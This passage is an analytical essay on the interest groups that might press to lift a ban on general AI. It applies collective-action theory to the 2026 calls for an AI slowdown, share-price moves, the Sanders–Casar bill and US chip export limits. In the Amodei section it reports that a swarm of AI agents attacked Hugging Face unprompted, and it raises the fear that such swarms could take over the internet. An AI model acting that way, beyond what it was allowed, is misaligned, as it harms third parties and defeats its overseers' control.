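# Interest groups that would press to lift a ban on general AI

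## What a ban on general AI would forbid, and why small groups organise better than large ones

A ban on general AI would make it illegal to build or run AI systems that can do most kinds of mental work and can pursue goals without step-by-step human direction. People who favour a ban mostly fear that humans would lose control of such systems, or that the few companies and governments in charge of them would become too powerful. But under a ban, chipmakers, cloud providers and their investors would lose sales, and companies that had hoped to enter the market would be shut out. Governments would give up a possible advantage over rivals, and patients might wait longer for cures. Any of these groups might press for the ban to end. Whether they would usually beat the people who want to keep it matters because a three-year ban would have different effects from a thirty-year one.

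No country has banned general AI, so nobody has fought to lift such a ban. The closest evidence comes from seven other fights. Three concern AI policy in 2025 and 2026: the calls by AI companies for a slowdown, the US limits on selling AI chips to China, and the campaign against state AI laws. Four concern older restrictions: the US ban on supersonic flight over land, the US ban on exporting crude oil, the moratoriums on nuclear tests, and the limits on US funding of embryonic stem cell research. Economists and political scientists have a theory about such fights, which these seven cases can test. Applying the theory to AI requires a list of who would lose from a ban, which depends on what the ban forbids.

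### General AI, tool AI and superintelligence

General AI is both broad and independent. AI that lacks either property, because it is limited to particular tasks or works under step-by-step human direction, is tool AI. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is tool AI, and so is a wide-ranging assistant that drafts a contract and waits for a lawyer to approve each step. A ban on general AI would leave both on the market. A ban on only superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across domains, would forbid less than a ban on general AI.

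*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes to ban general AI but keep AI tools legal. Aguirre reads the letters AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers systems with a high level of all three the most dangerous. A self-driving car would stay legal because it is autonomous but narrow. So would a system that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action of its own, because it is general and intelligent but not autonomous. A forbidden system would have to perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level. A law that used the looser standard of "most kinds of mental work" would forbid more systems, and sooner.

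The plan would regulate AI through limits on computing power, legal liability and licences. Developers would report their computation if it exceeded a threshold. Governments would cap the computation behind any one model at 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would also cap how fast a model may run. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would answer for the harm it did even if they had not been careless, and some executives could face criminal charges. A licensing agency would demand stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems. Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent general AI unless the cap is quite low, and relies on liability to make companies unwilling to build it.

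Under this arrangement, lobbyists could effectively end the ban without a vote to repeal it, by securing a higher cap, lighter liability or an agency that accepted weaker evidence of safety.

Legislators have mostly tried to ban superintelligence rather than general AI. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel presented ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit superintelligence and let the state monitor and restrict other systems. The government will not back it, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad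 range of tasks. Despite its name, the bill would therefore ban general AI too, although Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a ban on AI that exceeds human cognition.

One proposed ban already includes conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text of an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. These conditions protect the ban, but its opponents can also work to meet them. A company that wanted the prohibition lifted would pay for safety research to build scientific consensus and for advertising to win public support.

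### A line above the products on sale, or below them

Lawmakers could set the ban's threshold above every system now on sale. Customers would then keep everything they have, and the losses would fall on people who had counted on future products, such as investors, chipmakers with expansion plans and would-be entrants. If lawmakers set the threshold low enough to cover systems already in use, companies would have to withdraw them, and the businesses and households that rely on them would lose too. These users would know exactly what they had lost, whereas people who miss out on a product nobody has built yet would find their loss much harder to see.

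A fixed cap on training computation forbids more models as training runs grow, so delay in passing a ban enlarges the coalition against it. When Aguirre proposed the cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no model had been trained with that much computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the cap. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles about every five months. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. That is an outsider's estimate and could easily be wrong by enough to put the model under the cap. If it is right, a cap that would have withdrawn nothing in early 2025 would forbid a leading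 commercial model a year or so later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. According to the draft, nobody can feasibly stop people from using models that have already been released openly, but it aims to prevent large modifications to them. Developers would lose the right to build better models while users kept their old ones, so customers' anger would grow slowly as those models aged.

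Better methods also weaken a fixed cap on computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, after three years a developer could do with a fixed amount of computation what had once taken nearly sixteen times as much. Supporters of the ban would have to keep going back to the legislature or the agency to lower the cap, while their opponents could wait.

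Aguirre thinks the AI industry would lose less from a ban than it fears, since tool AI "would still be an enormous industry" and smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware. Aguirre also finds it baffling that venture capitalists would want general AI, because the companies that owned it would swallow the start-ups they fund. This is a good point, and it suggests that some investors would be better off while the ban lasts. But the argument is weak as a forecast of how the largest companies would behave, because a company compares its profits under the ban with its profits without it. Aguirre describes the prize as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output, and one per cent of that is a trillion dollars a year, so even a company that was rich under the ban could have an enormous reason to end it.

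Aguirre considers a cap enforceable because so few firms make the hardware. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia, AMD and Google are among the few companies that design them. Regulators would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, but such small groups also find it easiest to organise against a regulator.

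### Olson's argument

The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, contrary to what many political scientists of the time assumed. When a lobby wins the repeal of a law, everyone the law burdened benefits, including those who gave the lobby nothing. Each member of the group therefore does best by leaving the others to contribute. In a large group, one person's contribution also makes no noticeable difference to the result, so members lose nothing by withholding theirs. The temptation to let others provide a benefit one will receive anyway is called the free-rider problem. If everyone gives in to it, the lobby never forms, even though every member would have gained from it.

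Small groups can escape. Suppose that winning is worth V to the whole group, that one member receives a share F of the gain, and that the campaign costs C. That member will pay for the entire campaign alone if

F × V > C.

The other members then benefit for free. Olson called such a group "privileged" and noticed that its small members tend to exploit the large ones, because the member with the largest stake pays for the rest. Even a privileged group usually spends less than would be best for the group as a whole, because the member who pays ignores the others' gains and stops when its own extra gain no longer covers the extra cost.

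To organise, a large group must either compel its members to pay, as a union does where employees must join, or offer selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive. Olson's examples include the American Medical Association, which gave its members a medical journal and help with malpractice suits, and the farm bureaus, which offered members cheap insurance. Doctors and farmers joined for the services, and their dues paid for lobbyists as a by-product.

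The theory thus predicts that a concentrated interest, whose few members each gain or lose a lot, will have an advantage over a diffuse interest, whose many members each gain or lose a little. Legal scholars still use the theory. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Olson for the claim that the scattered interests of voters cannot compete with the narrow interests of a regulated industry, and warns that Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson argues against new laws for new technologies in general and would rather not have these rules, but the mechanism does not depend on that preference.

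### Five firms and 300 million citizens

Suppose, using invented figures, that lifting a ban on general AI is worth $50 billion a year to five firms, and that the largest would take 40 per cent of this, or $20 billion. Suppose also that a $200 million campaign would raise the chance of lifting the ban by 5 percentage points. The largest firm's expected gain is 5 per cent of $20 billion, or $1 billion in a single year. This is five times the cost of the campaign, so the firm would pay for all of it even if the other four contributed nothing.

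The 300 million citizens on the other side each value the ban at $300 a year, so together they have $90 billion a year at stake, far more than the firms. If money spent defending the ban works exactly as well as money spent attacking it, a citizen who gives $10 shifts the odds by 0.0000000025. Multiplying that by the $300 the ban is worth to the citizen gives an expected return of $0.00000075, less than a millionth of a dollar.

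For firms and citizens alike, a political contribution pays for itself with these numbers only if the contributor has more than $4 billion a year at stake, since 5 per cent of $4 billion is $200 million. Any firm with more than 8 per cent of the industry's gain has that much at stake, but no citizen comes close. Adding another hundred million citizens would not help, because it would raise their total stake but not each person's. If all 300 million gave 67 cents, they would match the firms' campaign and each get $15 of expected benefit, so the only difficulty is getting them to contribute.

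The example is an unreliable guide to real politics. It counts only one year, which understates what the firms would gain from a lasting repeal. It also assumes that all five want the ban lifted. If general AI would let one company crush the others, a firm that expected to lose that race might prefer to keep the ban. Only three or four firms would then press for repeal, and they would face opposition from within their own industry.

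The larger flaw is that people do give to causes. For a citizen who cares about the other 299,999,999 as much as about herself, a $10 gift is well worth making, because it protects an expected $225 of benefit across the population. It does not take many such people to start an organisation. Jack Walker, a political scientist who surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s, found that most citizen groups had begun with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or other patrons. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are non-profits of this general kind, which Olson's purely self-interested citizen would never have funded. Citizens also vote, which takes little effort, and politicians respond to votes even without a lobby, provided they believe that voters are watching. Public attention to an issue, known as salience, can therefore substitute for organisation while it lasts.

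### Which kind of politics a ban would create

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, sorted policies by whether their benefits and their costs fall on a few or on many.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | Social Security |
| Few | Few | Interest-group | Labour law that sets unions against employers |
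| Few | Many | Client | Licences that keep competitors out of a trade |
| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial | Car-safety and anti-pollution laws |

A ban on general AI looks at first like what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because it would protect everyone and the costs would fall on a few companies. Wilson thought laws of this kind pass when a skilled advocate, or policy entrepreneur, uses a scandal or crisis to rouse people who would otherwise stay passive, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. Such laws are vulnerable once passed, because the public loses interest while the companies keep opposing them.

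Repealing the ban would reverse its distribution of costs and benefits. A few firms would gain a lot, while the added risk would be spread over everyone. This is client politics, in which an organised group tends to get its way with little resistance. A ban can therefore be easy to repeal once the excitement has faded, even if it was hard to pass.

Firms that profit from the ban would change this. Makers of tool AI might fear competition from general AI, and so might companies that sell expert work it could replace. A leading developer might favour a limit set just above the capabilities of its own products, because it would stop anyone from overtaking them. With such firms involved, both the costs and the benefits of the ban would be concentrated, and the contest would become interest-group politics, in which each side has members who would pay for a campaign alone. Citizens who want to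 keep the ban would then have allies with money, though these allies would defend only the parts of the ban that they profit from.

If the ban's line were low enough to withdraw systems that much of the population used every day, many people would lose as well as gain, and the politics would move towards the majoritarian type. Party positions and public opinion would then matter more, and lobbyists less.

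### Waste, and pressure on the agency

Olson and Wilson ask who gains and who loses from a policy. Gary Becker, an economist at Chicago, also asked how much value the policy destroys. In a 1983 paper, he modelled politics as a contest between pressure groups in which one side gains at the other's expense. The losers lose a dollar for every dollar the winners gain if the policy wastes nothing, and more than a dollar if it is wasteful. Waste therefore strengthens a policy's opponents, because the losers have more reason to fight and the winners have less to fight for per dollar of harm. Becker concluded that, other things equal, efficient policies should tend to beat wasteful ones.

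In the invented example this favours the citizens. If repeal merely moved $50 billion from them to the firms, each citizen would lose $167. Each instead loses $300, so repeal destroys $40 billion a year, and Becker's reasoning implies that the citizens should resist harder. They do have more reason to, but at either figure a $10 gift would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar to its giver. Becker's model takes each group's success in controlling free riders as given. If a group has hardly any such success, the waste adds very little to its resistance.

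People disagree about how much a real ban would waste. If Aguirre is right that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, a ban wastes little, and its opponents should be weaker than the size of the industry suggests. Aguirre concedes one real drawback, that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. Someone who thinks general AI would bring those cures decades earlier, and that the danger is slight, will think the same ban wastes an enormous amount. Market prices can't settle the disagreement, because the ban's main benefit is preventing a catastrophe that might never have happened. How hard groups fight over the ban will depend on how much they believe it wastes, and a long period without disasters would probably raise their estimates.

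The contest may also take place out of sight. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, observe that the early models of Becker and others shed little light on how groups actually influence regulators, and offer a model in which an agency proposes a rule and an industry then pushes back. Call the strictness the agency wants x. Let α measure how costly lobbying is for the industry, and β how much trouble the lobbying makes for the agency. If the legislature has left the agency enough discretion, the final strictness is

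x − β/(2α).

An agency that wants a strictness of 10, with β at 8 and α at 1, settles on 6. If β is 20, it settles on zero, so it proposes no regulation and the industry does not have to lobby. A ban like Aguirre's, with an adjustable cap and an agency that judges evidence of safety, could be weakened in this way, and the industry's influence would not show up in a count of lobbying dollars.

### What the cases should look like if the theory is right

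- The side with the concentrated interest should organise first and spend more, and its one or two largest members should carry most of the cost. A campaign in which many small firms paid while the largest sat out would count against Olson.

- Would-be entrants should be feeble lobbyists for their numbers. They have little revenue, and none of them knows what share of the future market it would win, so none can be confident of clearing the threshold at which paying alone makes sense. The fight over supersonic flight is the test.

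- A ban should last longer where some firms profit from it. Ending it should then take a side payment, something given to those firms in return for dropping their opposition. American refiners, who could buy domestic crude more cheaply while producers could not export it, were in this position.

- Citizens who want a restriction kept should do best while salience is high, or where a patron already pays for an organisation. Repeal should tend to come in quiet periods, through waivers and adjusted thresholds as often as through open votes.

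- Pressure on a restriction should rise as the waste becomes larger or easier to see, and fall where people have a good substitute for what the law forbids.

- Strong feeling should not be enough to organise a large group. A patient who valued a cure at $10 million a year would still get only two and a half cents back from a $10 gift in the invented example. If patients did organise effectively over stem cells, there should be selective incentives or patrons behind it, and if there were none, the theory has a problem.

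- Governments should have no trouble organising, since they are few and each has a great deal at stake. Each can also abandon a moratorium by its own decision, without persuading a legislature that sits above it, so a shared ban among governments should be only as durable as the patience of its least satisfied member.

The arithmetic leaves out the default rule, which determines what happens if nobody acts. Defenders of a ban that lasts until it is repealed only have to block repeal, and Groll and O'Halloran note that large studies have found policy hard to change even under intense lobbying. But if the ban expires unless it is renewed, its defenders have to assemble a majority each time, and the firms only have to block renewal. If the default rule matters as much as this suggests, it should take a weaker coalition to end a restriction with an expiry date than a permanent one.

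## Who took which side when AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several firms that build the most capable AI systems asked for slower progress, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted AI developed as fast as possible. Olson's theory treats the companies that a restriction would burden as natural allies, but this public disagreement shows which of them expected to lose from a restriction and which thought they could tolerate one.

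### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the pace of improving their models' capabilities, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet.

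Anthropic promised to carry out one part of the plan at once by giving outside evaluators desks, laptops and roughly an employee's access, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stops rivals from coordinating. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the possible agreements from easiest to hardest, as Amodei ranks them: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself; and a pause in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development.

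Amodei hoped to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research, and did not want to halt training. That is a much milder request than a ban on general AI, because it would let Anthropic keep selling everything it sells now and still build general AI later.

### Who agreed, and on what terms

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He expected progress to stay rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and accepted that the safety work would be expensive. He also wanted US regulation and an agreement between the US and China (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was right. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, reposted the essay and wrote "Dario is right."

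They agreed less about who should write the rules. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Hassabis favours a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund it. Musk doubts that officials can judge a new model and would give competitors a week or two to test it. Altman would welcome federal rules but sees no need to wait for them or for an exemption from competition law. Under any of these schemes, the leading developers would have a large say in how fast they could go.

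### Who objected

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed the call for a slowdown. He argued that "we don't need any new laws" because market forces already discipline AI companies, which will hold a product back until they are confident that customers will like it. In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), published on 18 September, he wanted developers to go "as fast as we can". He also dismissed predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity as irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). The argument from market forces is weak against the danger that worried Amodei, because customers will punish a company for a bad product, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in this matter.

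David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, objected more sharply, telling the labs to stop pretending that they needed permission, according to *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to, and that making regulation a condition was like extortion. Sacks is right about the evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI accepted without waiting for a law. His argument is weaker when applied to speed. A lab that slows down alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, and most of the danger remains. This is the free-rider problem again, since each company would like the others to provide the safety. A private pact to slow down together might also be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

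Meta builds AI models too, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. He thought each lab should make its own models safe and already had reason to, because it would face "significant liability" for harm. Microsoft took a position in between. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not want "a handful of entities" in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of building advanced AI safely but thought Anthropic was adding to the danger by treating Claude too much like a person.

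Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set both the standards and the speed limit "behind an antitrust waiver". President Trump also resisted the calls for government action, mainly because he feared losing ground to China.

### Share prices on 14 September

Trading on the Monday after the essay gives a rough idea of who had money at stake. The closing prices for Samsung and SK Hynix come from Lee (2026), *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns*, and the others from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, an Associated Press report.

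| Company | Business | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −6.35% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips and consumer electronics | −4.05% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and AI | −2% |
| Adobe | Design software | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Design software | +7.8% |

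Some outlets reported that SoftBank's shares fell 13 per cent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, that was the day's low, and the shares recovered a little before the close.

The American market as a whole fell only 0.5 per cent, so Nvidia did about 3 percentage points worse than the average large company. Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk, at the bottom of the table, gained. Investors had marked down these software companies earlier because they feared that AI-powered competitors would undercut them, and now they bought the shares back. These companies would plausibly benefit from a ban. Communication services, the part of the American market that includes Google's parent company and Meta, rose 2.79 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Perhaps investors thought that a slower race would let such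 companies spend less on data centres, although one day's rise in a whole sector is weak evidence for that.

A fall in a share price is not the same thing as the company's stake. If news raises the probability of a slowdown by Δp, and a slowdown would destroy a fraction L of the company's value, the price should fall by about

Δp × L.

Nvidia's 3.4 per cent fall could therefore mean that investors thought a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely and expected it to cut the company's value by 34 per cent, or that they thought it 34 points more likely and expected a 10 per cent loss. The price alone doesn't show which. Few investors can have become certain of a slowdown over one weekend, so the fall probably understates what Nvidia would lose if a slowdown happened. A ban on general AI would hurt Nvidia more than a slowdown.

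Other news also moved prices that day. Oil had jumped after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly touched 5 per cent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates on the Wednesday. Altman had also said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, so SoftBank would have to wait longer for its money. ABC News' *Asian shares mixed, SoftBank shares plunge after calls to slow AI industry* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Morningstar who attributed the fall to the chance that regulators, or further accidents, would slow AI. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the 10.7 per cent fall.

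South Korean shares rebounded on the Wednesday as investors looked for bargains among chip companies, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026). The losing streak had begun before the essay came out. By 22 September the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, had closed at 7,017.91 (Park, 2026, *KOSPI loses early gains as US tech rally fails to lift market*), about 1.6 per cent above its level before the essay. Investors may just have decided that no slowdown was coming, so that Δp fell back towards zero while L stayed the same. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allianz Global Investors, reasoned roughly this way on the Monday, when he doubted that the rest of the industry would agree to slow down. The rebound therefore does not show that chipmakers had little at stake.

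### Why developers parted from their suppliers

Chipmakers' revenue from AI is a cost to AI developers. In a made-up example, two rival labs each spend $100 billion a year on computing, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut back to $60 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $40 billion, while their suppliers lose $80 billion in sales. Developers can therefore gain from a slowdown that binds all of them, but Nvidia would probably lose from one.

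*刚刚，暴跌11%，超级巨头利空突袭，日韩股市大跌* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), reports that Anthropic signed computing deals worth $517 billion in eleven months, and that OpenAI expected its spending on computing to reach about $750 billion by 2030. Commitments on this scale limit how far the labs can slow down, because the labs must earn the money to pay for them. Amodei denied that pacing meant investing less. If that is true, the suppliers have little to fear, but investors did not seem to believe it on the Monday. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, warned that real cuts by Anthropic and OpenAI would do substantial harm to financial markets.

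Developers would also take the blame for a disaster, and they depend on staff who worry about one. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning shortly before the essay appeared. A chipmaker's engineers are further from the danger, and the company faces less legal risk if a disaster happens.

Meta's position is hard to explain, because it buys enormous numbers of chips and ought to welcome a cheaper race. One possible explanation is that Meta is behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, and a company that is behind loses more from a limit that freezes everyone's position. Gomez's complaint fits this explanation. Musk's endorsement of the slowdown does not, since xAI is also behind, but Musk had been warning about AI for many years and may have endorsed the slowdown out of sincere concern.

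### Did the leading labs want protection from competitors?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit the company rather than the public. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in the essay and replies that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit".

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes it odd to present the slowdown as a sacrifice. According to 证券时报, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before the essay appeared. Evaluators, audits and tests also cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they are a greater burden on small companies.

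A speed limit could either hurt or protect the leading companies. If it applies only to the most capable systems, it restricts the leaders first and gives the others time to catch up. If it limits how fast each company may improve, it keeps the leaders in front. Amodei wrote of "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which a law could implement in either way. Investors did not trade as though they expected the labs to become a protected cartel. Shares in SoftBank and SpaceX, the publicly traded companies with the most direct stakes in OpenAI and xAI, fell. But the delay to OpenAI's share sale may also have affected SoftBank's shares, and 2 per cent is not a big move for SpaceX, so this is only weak evidence in the labs' favour.

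A better test is whether the labs made sacrifices that their rivals did not. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, proposed such a test in September, saying the slowdown would be real if Anthropic postponed its share sale or announced six months without pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. OpenAI postponed its own sale, and Altman cited safety as the reason. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and was still amending the paperwork in November.

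Anthropic did accept some costs later. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Six weeks is about a quarter of what Luria asked for. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The pause in releases could cost Anthropic more, because it holds back products the company could otherwise sell.

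The follow-up essay also proposes legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing itself. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little need for the speed limit. All this suggests that the company believes its own warnings and has chosen the remedies that burden it least.

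The labs' sincerity matters less to the politics of a ban than what they would lose from it. They have offered to develop general AI more slowly, but a ban would stop them from developing it at all. If a ban passed, they would probably propose their own plan as a replacement, and their record of asking for regulation would make them more persuasive than Nvidia.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, eleven days after the essay, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that went much further. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors' own summary also counts systems that only match human performance. The bill would also halt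 development of the most advanced systems below that line until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before building such a system and get its approval before deploying one. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Roll Call says the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. This clause could matter more than the main ban because, if officials read it broadly, it might cover products that people already use. Amodei's September essay says that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception and that this is totally different today. Casar, however, said that the bill would not pause all AI.

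The pause lasts until the department issues its rules, so it continues if nobody does anything. To end it, companies that dislike regulation would have to lobby for Congress to fund the regulator and for the regulator to issue the rules quickly.

Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. People in such jobs may well lose money from a pause, so their support is hard to explain by self-interest. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Casar said some people in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

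Sanders used the labs' own warnings against them, arguing that if their leaders admitted to losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. Amodei and Altman had asked only for a slower race, but within two weeks they had helped make the case for stopping it.

Congress has not passed the bill, which had no number when the sponsors unveiled it and was unlikely to pass under Republican control. It will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Their chances should be better then, because Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the sponsors also want Democratic presidential hopefuls to take up the ban.

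### People who already use AI agents

A strict ban on general AI would also take some products away from ordinary customers. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users of all its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Most of them would probably keep what they have, because a chatbot that answers questions and waits for the next one is tool AI. People who use agents, which act on their own for long stretches, could lose them. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and have been open to anyone who pays $20 a month since 2 December.

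Whether a ban would catch these products depends on its wording. Aguirre's expert-level standard might spare them, but a looser one might not.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month presumably values the agent at $240 a year or more. That is close to the $300 a year at which each citizen valued the ban in the invented example, so users have the same trouble organising as the ban's defenders. But the companies that sell agents can reach every user on screen and organise them. TikTok tried this in March 2024, when a message in its app prompted so many calls to Congress that some offices struggled to handle them. The House still passed the bill against TikTok within a week, though President Trump later put off enforcing the law. Users may therefore be better at softening the enforcement of a ban than at preventing one.

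Businesses are more dangerous opponents of a ban than households. 证券时报 attributes Anthropic's rush to buy computing power to explosive growth in Claude Code and Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. A company that has rebuilt a department around such agents could lose millions of dollars a year without them, and it probably already employs a lobbyist.

| Group | Stake | Position in autumn 2026 |
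|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Would lose general AI under a ban; might save money and keep their lead under a shared slowdown | For a slowdown in which they help to set the terms |
| xAI | Behind the leaders; part of SpaceX, whose shares fell 2% | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay |
| Meta | Behind the leaders; sells a personal agent | Against a coordinated slowdown |
| Microsoft | Sells AI and cloud computing | For pacing, if a few labs do not control it |
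| Smaller developers such as Cohere | Might have to follow rules that larger rivals wrote | Gomez opposed leaving the rules to a few labs |
| Nvidia | Sells the chips; shares fell 3.4% | Against a slowdown and against new laws |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | Sell memory chips; shares fell 6.35% and 4.05% | None reported |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI; shares fell 10.7% | None reported |
| Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk | Could lose customers to AI; shares rose 5% to 8% | None reported |
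| Employees of AI companies | Their jobs, and their own safety | Some endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Users of agents | Would lose products they already use under a strict ban | No organised position |

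## Chipmakers and the US limits on selling AI chips to China

Since October 2022 the US government has limited the AI chips that American companies may sell to China. Nvidia has spent four years fighting these limits, though nobody has yet imposed the slowdown it opposed in September. The limits are much milder than a ban on general AI, because they close one market and leave chipmakers free to sell the same products in most others. Officials have both tightened and relaxed them, and Congress is now close to writing them into law.

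### Chips designed to fit under the limit

According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), President Biden's staff spent two years preparing the controls. They considered America's lead in AI critical to national security and accepted that protecting it might reduce Nvidia's sales.

The October 2022 rules required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for chips that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100, exceeded both. Nvidia slowed their connections to get under the second threshold and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, rewrote the thresholds to cover these chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has plenty of fast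 memory, so it is weak at training new models but good at running finished ones.

All of this was legal, and it kept much of the Chinese market open to Nvidia for two and a half years. AI developers would probably respond to a cap on computation the same way, by building systems just below it.

### How Nvidia lost the H20 and won back more

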